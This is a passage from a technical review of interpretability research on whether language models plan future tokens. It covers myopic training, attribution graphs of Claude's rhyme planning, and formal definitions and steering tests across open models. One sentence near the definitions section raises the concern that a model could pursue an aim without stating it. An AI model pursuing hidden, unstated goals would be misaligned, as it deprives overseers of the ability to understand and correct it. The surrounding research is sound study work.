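Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for such information. In pre-caching, the model computes something to help with a later token, even though it does not help with the present one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and this happens to help later too. For example, information that the arena is in New York City helps the model predict "New" and then "York".

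Ordinary training can reward pre-caching, because an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the loss, or prediction error, at position $j$. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \geq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward computation at one position that helps prediction at a later one. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still use breadcrumbs but is not trained to pre-cache. The myopia gap, its loss minus that of a normally trained model, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

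They first built an artificial task that a small transformer could solve well only by computing some values in advance. In one version, normal training reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic training reached 1.03, little better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that could not use information from earlier positions reached 5.33. So breadcrumbs seem to provide most of the benefit of context in a model of this size.

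The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Wu and colleagues concluded that the larger ones plan in a way that small models cannot. But all the Pythia models started from normally trained weights, so the myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching from that earlier training.

This standard defines planning by what training rewards, measured as an average over many texts. The myopia gap does not show which later word a model has prepared for, or where it stores the preparation. Rhyme allows a more specific test. At the end of a couplet's first line, the model only has to output the start of the second line, but it could already represent that line's last word.

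### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a word in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They studied several tasks with the same method, including writing a poem.

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the model's neurons contribute. The transcoder has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, which the researchers identified by reading texts that activate each feature. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a replacement model that behaves approximately like the original.

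For a given prompt, the analysis then has four steps:

1. The researchers run the prompt and record the active features. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others.
2. They add error terms to make up the difference between the replacement and the original. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size indicates how much the features leave unexplained.
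3. Starting from the output word, they calculate which features contributed to it, which earlier features contributed to those, and so on. The resulting network of causes is an attribution graph.
4. They remove the weak contributions and group related features by hand.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contains a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

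An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers strengthened or suppressed the features in the original model. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. Some effects on other features followed automatically from the way they intervened, so they regarded changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

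### The carrot couplet

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense in a poem about a carrot.

If Claude improvised, the graph should contain separate paths for sound and meaning that meet only at the last position. If Claude planned, features for possible rhyme words should be active earlier and influence the ending.

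The researchers traced the causes of "rabbit" and found an important group of them at the newline token, which separates the two lines. Features at "it", the end of the first line, activated features for words that rhyme with "it". These activated features for particular candidates, including "rabbit" and "habit". This happened before Claude had output any of the second line. The candidate features then contributed to other features at the last position before the output, which made "rabbit" the most likely next word.

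Jenner and colleagues had followed one line of play in Leela, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku two possible endings for the line of verse were active at once. This is closer to search, but search also requires the network to evaluate the alternatives. The graph contains candidates that fit the sound and the subject, but it does not show Claude working out a whole line of verse for each and comparing the results.

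### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". They then suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but did not rhyme.

The second result is harder to explain as improvisation, because a model that chose a rhyme for "grab it" only at the last position would not be expected to produce "green". Suppression alone is weaker evidence, partly because in this study it means pushing features to a negative multiple of their normal value. That is a stronger intervention than ablation, and it could discourage a word more than the absence of a plan for it would.

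As a control, the researchers applied the combined intervention at each position in turn. It changed the probability of the final word only when applied at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so intervening on them elsewhere would be expected to have no effect. But the researchers could inject the "green" feature at any position, so its failure elsewhere suggests that later computation takes the ending specifically from the newline.

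To test whether the plan affected more than the final word, the researchers computed a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the newline contributed to features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit". When the researchers had Claude rewrite the whole line 500 times for each intervention, the line's structure changed to fit the new ending. They describe this as working backward from a goal.

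The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the first line "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green" when "green" was injected, and described books with pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected.

The hopping pages could also mean that the injected feature simply makes the whole line more about rabbits. One of the lines the researchers present as a success ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word. But a general theme would not explain why the injected word so often comes last, in a line whose grammar leads up to it.

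The 70% figure is how often researchers could impose an ending, so it doesn't show how often Claude plans one. Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either Claude did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word it planned.

### What the researchers expected and what they fixed in advance

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, says the researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". According to the paper, which is milder, they initially hypothesised that the model was improvising.

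Both accounts appeared on the same day, after the result was known, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally preregister their hypotheses. The only evidence that they expected improvisation is therefore their own statement. If they did, they were less likely to be biased toward interpreting ambiguous features as a plan. Jenner, by contrast, had expected from the start to find search in Leela.

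Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the finding as contradicting the view that language models are sophisticated autocomplete and only predict the next word. Wu and colleagues had already shown that planning ahead is compatible with next-word prediction, because training a model to predict the next word can also reward preparation for later ones.

Before the analysis, the researchers had two rival hypotheses and a task that could distinguish between them, because the first line restricts the ending long before the model reaches it. They had no formal criterion for planning and had not specified how early a feature must appear, how strongly it must affect the ending, or whether it must also affect the words in between.

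In their discussion, Lindsey and colleagues list three signs of planning: the model considers several alternatives, its preference for one of them affects what it writes, and it works backward from the ending. These are reasonable conditions, but the researchers stated them as a description of what they had found. Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study) later explicitly required that a planned word influence the words before it.

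Without a criterion, the word "planning" could apply to much simpler behavior than the rabbit result. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers gave the example of Claude answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To choose "An" over "A", the model has to take into account that the next word starts with a vowel. The researcher called this "very, very small scale planning", a usage under which almost any correct choice between "a" and "an" would count as planning.

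The researchers also did not train a probe for the chosen word, which would have required deciding in advance what to look for. They traced the attribution graph from "rabbit" back to the newline without specifying that position beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues see this as the main advantage of their approach. They argue that simpler tools such as probes can often test a hypothesis, but that finding the right hypothesis is usually harder.

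This freedom has a limit, because the graph can only contain concepts for which the transcoder has learned features. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) studied smaller models whose transcoders had distinct groups of features for rhymes but none for types of code or kinds of cooking. The study concludes that the models might still plan in those areas, in a form this method cannot locate. A plan for a rhyme may have been relatively easy to find because it can consist of a single familiar word.

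### One couplet in detail

Lindsey and colleagues present the full chain, from the sound of the first line to candidate words and then to the wording of the second line, only for the carrot couplet. They also injected new endings into 25 other poems. Later researchers complained, in a project report on the funding site Manifund, that Anthropic had offered only "a single piece of evidence" for one prompt. This criticism is partly right, but it overlooks the 25 other poems.

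"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample. The researchers' graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One couplet shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does so or whether it plans in ordinary prose.

The method also doesn't explain the attention patterns, which the replacement model copies from the original. A graph can therefore show that information from the newline reaches the last position, but not why the last position attends to the newline. Anthropic says that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools.

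Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers could not repeat the interventions on the same model. They tested open models instead, with mixed results. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), for example, interventions at the newline had no effect, but that study did not try suppressing an active planned-word feature, which the Claude study had done.

### Repeats on later Claude models

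In May 2026, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues returned to the carrot couplet in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a different tool on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers looked mainly for repeated themes. At the newline, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

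To test whether this mattered, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and took the difference, $\Delta$. They then steered the model at the newline only:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ is the size of the change relative to $h$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. This is a large intervention, since the added vector is at least half as long as the original activation. It succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

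In a more precise test on Opus 4.6, the researchers replaced the whole activation at the newline with the one reconstructed from the edited description, but the ending did not change. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several positions or matter most at a different layer, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This supports the original finding without relying on the transcoder's features.

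Another weakness of the Opus 4.6 result is that the model may have memorized the couplet. The couplet had been public since March 2025, and the unedited completion that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show for Opus 4.6 matches Claude 3.5 Haiku's line word for word. If Opus 4.6 saw the poem in training, "rabbit" at the newline could be a memory of that line. An unpublished couplet would have avoided this problem.

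*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of newer Claude models, uses a different couplet. For each word in the vocabulary, its method finds a direction in the activations that on average makes the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later. After the first line "The soldier marched into the night", the direction for "fight" was prominent at the start of the second line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light".

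The change from "coming" to "morning" occurs before the rhyme, which suggests that the planned ending influenced the choice of an earlier word, as "rabbit" had influenced "like a" in the carrot couplet. But the researchers made the swap at every position, including the one where the model produced "coming" or "morning". The experiment therefore supports backward planning but doesn't show that the model had stored the plan at the line break.

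## 2025–2026: definitions that require a plan to shape the words before it

Lindsey and colleagues listed the signs of planning only after finding them in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two later studies turned that result into conditions that researchers can test on other models and tasks. Both require that a model represent a later word in advance and that this representation influence the words leading up to that word.

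### Two conditions for a planned word

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) wanted a test that would separate planning from improvisation on any task. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features, as the transcoders in the Claude study do. Each active feature $f$ adds its own direction $d_f$ to the activations.

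Suppose a model is about to output the token $y_n$ and will later output $y_m$. In the carrot couplet, $y_n$ could be "like" and $y_m$ could be "rabbit". A feature at an earlier position $t$, such as the newline, counts as planning for $y_m$ if it meets two conditions:

1. **Future-token encoding.** The researchers multiply $d_f$ by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The future token $y_m$ must be among the $K$ highest scores. In the worked examples, $K$ is ten.
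2. **Precursor influence.** The researchers change the activations at position $t$ from $h_t$ to $h_t - \alpha d_f$ and let the model continue. This must change the next token $y_n$, change at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and remove $y_m$ from the text.

If a feature promotes $y_m$ but affects it only at the last position before it appears, the feature counts as improvisation.

Nainani and colleagues state four assumptions behind the definition, which they do not present as complete. The first is that if a model is planning for a word, features related to that word help to compute the next token. The second is that a feature that promotes a word in the output vocabulary is related to that word. The third is that planning affects the words leading up to the planned word. The fourth is that subtracting a feature's direction suppresses the concept it represents.

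### Searching 42 million combinations

The team tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers and about 16,000 features per layer. Over 100 tokens, that makes roughly 42 million combinations of feature and position (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip). The researchers therefore narrowed the search in steps:

1. They find a small set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction of the next token when all other features are zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
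2. They keep the features that promote some token from later in the output. Features at the same layer and position that promote the same token form a group, with about 50 in each.
3. They suppress each group at several strengths and check for the three changes.
4. For groups that pass, they work backward to find the earliest position where suppression still removes the future token.
5. They test the remaining features just before the future token, to find those that count as improvisation.

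A case is labeled "can't say" if the future token already appears in the prompt, because the feature may be a memory of the prompt instead of a plan. In one coding task, a feature for the word "for" passed both conditions, but "for" had appeared earlier in the same program. The label also covers interventions that make the model produce nonsense. When the researchers suppressed a feature for the minus sign in another task, the minus sign disappeared, as the definition requires, but the model wrote one faulty line of code followed by rows of quotation marks.

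This category makes the method more cautious than a yes-or-no test, but it excludes a common kind of plan. A program often has to reuse a name from its instructions, and a model could plan that reuse many tokens in advance.

### Gemma's couplet and its code

Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features met both conditions at any point in the line. Nainani and colleagues then manually inspected the features behind the final word. Some responded to sounds such as "/t/" and "/et/", and others to expressions of compulsion such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last position. The researchers concluded that Gemma had probably improvised.

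The inspection supports this conclusion for the word "habit". It does not show whether the sound features had influenced the line earlier, because a feature for a sound need not promote any particular word and could fail the first condition.

The coding test used 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma (trained further to follow requests) solves. The procedure labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 (60%) got neither label. Gemma also switched between planning and improvisation from one token to the next, and the paper gives no rule for combining these results into one label per problem. The counts therefore show that both labels occur, but they are weak evidence of how often Gemma plans.

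One problem was to sort a list of (school subject, mark) pairs by mark. Gemma's solution was `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so the `1` selects the second item in each pair. The digit appears nowhere in the instructions. Just before Gemma output the comma after `sorted(marks`, a feature at the word `sorted` already promoted the token "1", which comes eight tokens after the comma.

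When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for "1", Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, then ended the function without writing the "1". They infer that Gemma writes the comma because it is planning to write the "1".

The three changes are less independent than they seem, because once Gemma closes the bracket, there is no place for a sorting key and the other two changes follow. Perhaps the intervention only made the comma less likely. A useful control would be to write the comma for Gemma, keep the feature suppressed, and see whether the model still produces `x[1]`.

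Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, ran a similar control on a different task. They asked the larger model Gemma3 27B how many keys are left after four of seven are lost. It normally answers "Now there are 3". When they steered the activations at the question mark towards the answer "1", the model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, it never answered "1", so the changed verb alone could not explain the changed number. This prompt was unusually responsive to steering, which turned a "3" into a "1" only 9% of the time across the test questions.

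A more serious weakness appears in another of Gemma's coding problems. Asked to "find the nth tetrahedral number", Gemma used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for the "2" in this formula back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. At that point Gemma has not yet processed the words "nth tetrahedral number", so the feature cannot be a plan for this formula. Suppressing it still produced all three required changes, which shows that an intervention can meet the conditions by disturbing the output in some other way.

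The team also ran the base version of Gemma, without instruction tuning, on the 24 labelled problems. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 24, all six would have been planning problems about 1.3% of the time. The planning problems may just be harder, though. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning improves how the model chooses between plans the base model can already form.

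### Forward and backward planning as separate requirements

Hanna and Ameisen give two conditions, and a model must meet both to count as planning:

1. **Forward planning.** The model has an internal representation of a token or concept that causes it to output that token or concept later than the next position.
2. **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to produce a context that "licenses" the planned token, which means that the words leading up to it make it fit.

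An earlier version of the paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025), called this definition "stringent".

The first condition excludes the model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, unless a representation of a later number causes the model to output that number. The second excludes cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the model has planned forward but not backward, unless its representation of "Austin" helps to produce "is".

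Hanna and Ameisen also repeated a probing experiment by Dong and colleagues to test how misleading decodability can be. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces an animal. Before a model began to write, a probe could often predict which of four animals the model would choose. For Llama-3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 at almost every layer.

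The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last position of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, which shows that the activations the probe read had little control over the choice. This does not prove that the models had no plan, because relevant information may also exist at earlier positions, which the researchers left unchanged. The sentences also gave little sign of preparation. A model might write "a small, curious fox", but the same description fits many other animals.

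### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

As a simple test of both conditions, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", and the model has to choose "an" before it outputs the noun. The dataset contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 require "a" and 105 require "an".

The experiments used Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models of all sizes usually produced "a" when it was correct but had more trouble with "an".

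| Number of weights | Correct use of "an" | Active features for the planned word when "an" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never, since the models always choose "a" | Very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Intermediate, improving with size | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80% | Many in both cases |

The small models fail despite having the knowledge they need. In a related task, they had to continue a text in which four of the five dogs left, starting from "Now there". They could calculate that one dog remained but wrote "there are 1 dog".

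The researchers looked for planning features at the last word of the prompt. A feature counted if it promoted the expected noun or its beginning, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. They then set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

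A simple association could also explain the result. The direction for "accountant" might happen to resemble the direction that makes the model output "an". Some other part of the network could detect that an article is needed and promote both "a" and "an", and the resemblance would then favour "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while freezing all other features at their usual values, so that "accountant" could influence the article only directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. In the normal network, the "accountant" features therefore seem to work mainly by activating other features, which then promote "an".

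Hanna and Ameisen report that the models showed similar mechanisms when writing "an accountant" and "there is 1 dog left". This is their reply to the possible objection that "an accountant" is a single unit to the model, like one long word. A single unit is much less plausible in "there is 1 dog left".

The mechanism did not transfer reliably to other languages. In Spanish, a model must choose "el" or "la" before a noun, and Qwen-3 never got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. The researchers found few planning features for Spanish, and changing them had little effect. They had more success with Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, but this test used only ten sentences.

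A member of the Claude team had called the choice of "An" before "astronomer" planning on a very small scale. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment makes that description testable. A correct article counts as planning only if the representation of the noun helped cause it.

### Couplets with a planned sound and unplanned wording

A couplet requires a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen used Qwen-3 32B to generate 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the models being tested could not have memorised the couplets. Each model then wrote a second line. The model with 14 billion weights produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if pairs that share only a vowel sound also count.

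The features behind successful rhymes suggest how the models produce them. After the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the largest model traced wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active. These led the model to attend back to the end of the first line and copy information about the "-ayed" sound, which helped it produce "laid".

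To check this account, the researchers boosted the end-of-line detectors near the start of the second line, and all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. When they suppressed the detectors, the models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before. These results make the case against long-range planning stronger than a failed search for planning would, because they support another explanation of how the models find the rhyme.

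To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added strongly boosted ones from a different couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but it is a weak form, because a feature for "-ayed" at the word "stayed" may only record how that word sounds. The model could use that record near the end of the next line without representing any choice about the future in the first.

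To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had worded the steered line to prepare for that rhyme, that line should have led to it more often, but the two lines led to it about equally often. Steering succeeded in fewer than half of the cases, so better wording could have raised the rate.

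In the larger models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling. The sound features therefore influenced the intermediate words, but did not make the new rhyme fit them better. Nainani and colleagues require only that an intermediate word change, so this result would satisfy that part of their definition. Hanna and Ameisen require the change to be useful, which is closer to what "planning" usually means.

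Maar and colleagues nevertheless found signs of backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen-3 models. They showed the model a finished second line without its last word or the line before it, and had the model fill in the ending. The model's word had the original rhyme more often than expected by chance.

This test may be too easy, because a model can pass it without having prepared for the rhyme. Suppose a model improvises "The sailor steered his ship into the" and then needs a rhyme for "tight". It will probably choose "night" over "kite" because "night" fits the sentence, and "night" would still be a likely ending without the first line. Hanna and Ameisen avoid this problem by comparing two lines for the same new rhyme.

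### Steering towards a word in prose

In a minority of couplets, the Qwen-3 models had features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspected that these features support planning over a few words. The researchers strongly activated such features while the models continued 100 fragments of simple children's stories, with no rhyme to prepare for.

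The output had to contain the chosen word, remain coherent and adapt the preceding words to it. One story about a girl who saw a cat and followed it became one in which "She saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream". The best-performing model, with 14 billion weights, met all three requirements in only 10% of its outputs.

The rate rose with model size, which Hanna and Ameisen interpret as a sign that short-range planning is emerging. They say their uncertainty is rather high, and the results depended on steering strength. A feature that represents the phrase "in the night" could also promote each word of the phrase in turn, without the model working back from the last word.

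### Plans that the definitions can miss

Nainani and colleagues require the next token to change, which seems to exclude plans that take effect later. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The first three words stayed the same, so a test that checked only the word after the newline would have detected no plan.

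The search procedure partly solves this problem because it repeats the test for every word. At "like", it can still suppress a feature back at the newline, which would change the next word. A plan therefore counts only once it affects the output, though the model may already hold it before then. This follows from the first of the team's four assumptions, that a plan takes part in computing the next token.

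Nainani and colleagues require a plan to change an intermediate token, but a model about to write "an accountant" has no token between "an" and "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen's clearest example of planning would therefore fail the test, even though Nainani and colleagues describe their criteria as working at any distance. A plan that makes a word less likely would also fail if that word remained the most likely choice, whereas Hanna and Ameisen measure changes in probability.

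Identifying features by the words they promote creates a different bias. A plan to end on "-ight" might be spread over "night", "light" and "bright", or take a form that promotes none of them directly. Qwen-3 often represents a rhyme through separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. Hanna and Ameisen needed a special rule to find these features, based on short pieces of text that share a sound, and they say it still misses many. Even a plan for a specific word can take an unexpected form. The answer in the Spanish test was "el pulpo", but the relevant features responded to the English word "octopus".

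This seems to matter for rhyme. Maar and colleagues could steer many models towards a new rhyme sound, but steering towards one specific word was much less effective. In Gemma2 9B, steering towards a specific word changed the probability of ending on "night" or "light" by at most 20 percentage points. If smaller models mainly plan sounds, a test for planned words will tend to classify them as improvising. Nainani and colleagues' result for the carrot couplet is open to this objection.

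Hanna and Ameisen's second condition raises the question of how to classify a plan that doesn't affect the steps before it. The forum post *axes of planning in llms partial lit review* describes two robots that each travel a mile north every day, one to reach the North Pole and the other with no destination. Similarly, a model might settle on a final word at the start of a sentence and never need to adjust the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen would call this forward planning but not latent planning, their term for planning that meets both conditions.

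In their experiments, the models had about as many features for the coming noun before "a" as before "an". Removing these features mattered only for "an", because the models would have chosen "a", the usual article, anyway. Under this definition, a model can therefore represent "doctor" and "accountant" in the same way but count as planning only for "accountant". *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) also reports that models preserve information about correct continuations they do not use.

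Hanna and Ameisen defend the stricter definition by describing planning as reasoning about the steps needed to reach a goal, so a representation of the goal alone is not a plan. But the cases this excludes are important given why they study planning. They are concerned that a model could pursue an aim without stating it, and such an aim could matter even if it did not shape the words before it took effect. For studying that risk, their separate results for forward planning may be more informative than the combined verdict.

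## 2026: rhyme tests across many open models

Nainani and colleagues, and Hanna and Ameisen, tested their definitions with features, which can only be found by training extra networks for each model. In 2026, Maar and colleagues, and Ma and Rui, used methods that needed less computation, so they could compare many models, but these methods reveal less about what a model represents. A third study, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, used existing open transcoders to repeat part of the Claude experiment on two small models.

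### Steering 23 models towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues also test for forward and backward planning separately. In couplets, they look for a planned sound, so a model can pass without choosing "night" in advance, as long as it represents that the line will end in "-ight".

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, 1,050 in total. In each family, 85 lines were used to compute steering directions and 20 were kept for testing. The 23 models tested came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 and 32 billion weights. Most sizes were tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

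To steer from one rhyme family to another, the researchers computed

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation for a family's lines at one layer and one position. The position was either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. They added $s$ there and let the model write the second line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

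The forward score is the share of steered lines that end in the new rhyme family. In nearly all models, it was close to the rate at which the unsteered model rhymed. It was well below that rate only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were among the weakest at rhyming. Larger models generally rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more consistently than base models.

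Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence of forward planning, because changing a position that held no plan should not predictably change how the second line ends. But steering may only change the model's record of how "wing" sounds, as with Hanna and Ameisen's sound features. An improvising model would also use that record when it reached the end of the second line.

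The backward scores measure whether steering also affects the earlier words. The researchers repeated their gap-filling test on steered lines, asking the model to complete the second line without seeing the first. The word it added belonged to the new rhyme family about as often as it had belonged to the original family without steering. In another test, they ran the model over the same second line with and without steering and counted the positions where its preferred next word changed. In one Gemma-3-27B example, the preference changed from "it" to "all" right after the line's first word, "Now". Larger models had more of these changes, but model size had much less effect on how early in the line they began.

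For the gap-filling test, Maar and colleagues estimated the chance rate from how often the new word fell into one of the other nine families. A model that chose words without regard to rhyme should on average score no better than that, so a few lines that happen to suit "night" cannot explain the result. Subject matter might explain it, because first lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably more often about darkness or the sky. Those words would then be more likely in a second line on the same subject, even if the model had not planned the rhyme. The steering directions are averages over such lines, so they may partly reflect the subject too. The researchers reduced this risk by rewriting families in which many lines ended in the same word.

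Maar and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about 20 nouns, in pairs such as "elephant" and "whale". Steering from "elephant" towards "whale" at the end of the question made "a" more common and "an" less common, and this pattern held in all 23 models. The target noun itself appeared much less often than in answers to questions written for it. They conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as one billion weights.

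The study's most detailed evidence comes from Gemma-2-9B. Two of its attention heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mostly affect the output near the end of the second line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the second began "And stood for years, enduring". The model preferred to continue with "every trick", but steering it towards "-ain" rhymes changed its preference to "sun and rain". The researchers then ran the model without steering and replaced only the two heads' outputs with those from the steered run. Across four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between continuations. Choosing "sun" over "every" prepares for "rain" two words later, so this is backward planning over a short distance. However, the researchers picked the positions they tested because steering had a large effect there.

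Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. This effect is harder to explain as a change to the sound of a word, because a newline has no sound. Gemma-2-9B also has a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night" and on the newline after a first line ending in such a word. It is not active on the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond to the newline in this way.

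### A rhyme that is present but unused

Ma and Rui say a position in the text holds a "planning-compatible" representation if a linear probe predicts the coming rhyme word from the activations there much better than from those at other positions. They distinguish this from a "causally active planning site", a position where replacing the activations with those from a prompt with a different rhyme often makes the model switch to that rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) families.

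The probes were trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200. The rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the newline. In ordinary text, a probe for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but the newline probe for rhymes did far better.

The more demanding test compares the newline with the first token of the second line. If information about the rhyme simply persisted in the activations, both positions should be about equally informative. In Gemma 3, the newline's advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. The advantage was also clear in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, but it could not be distinguished from zero in those with up to 8 billion weights, so these smaller models do not clearly meet even the weaker condition.

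For the causal test, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts, such as first lines ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They replaced one prompt's activations with the other's at a single position, across all layers, and generated 20 endings per pair. Replacing the last word's activations switched the rhyme in 76% of samples for the largest Qwen3 model, 85% for the largest Gemma 3 and 75% for the largest Llama 3. Replacing the newline's activations switched it in 67% of samples for Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% for the other 13 models.

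Gemma-3-27B differs because it copies the rhyme to the newline partway through its 62 layers. Patching one layer at a time reveals when this happens:

1. In the early layers, replacing the last word's activations changes the rhyme, while replacing the newline's does not.
2. In layers 28 and 30, attention heads at the newline read from the last word and copy information about its rhyme.
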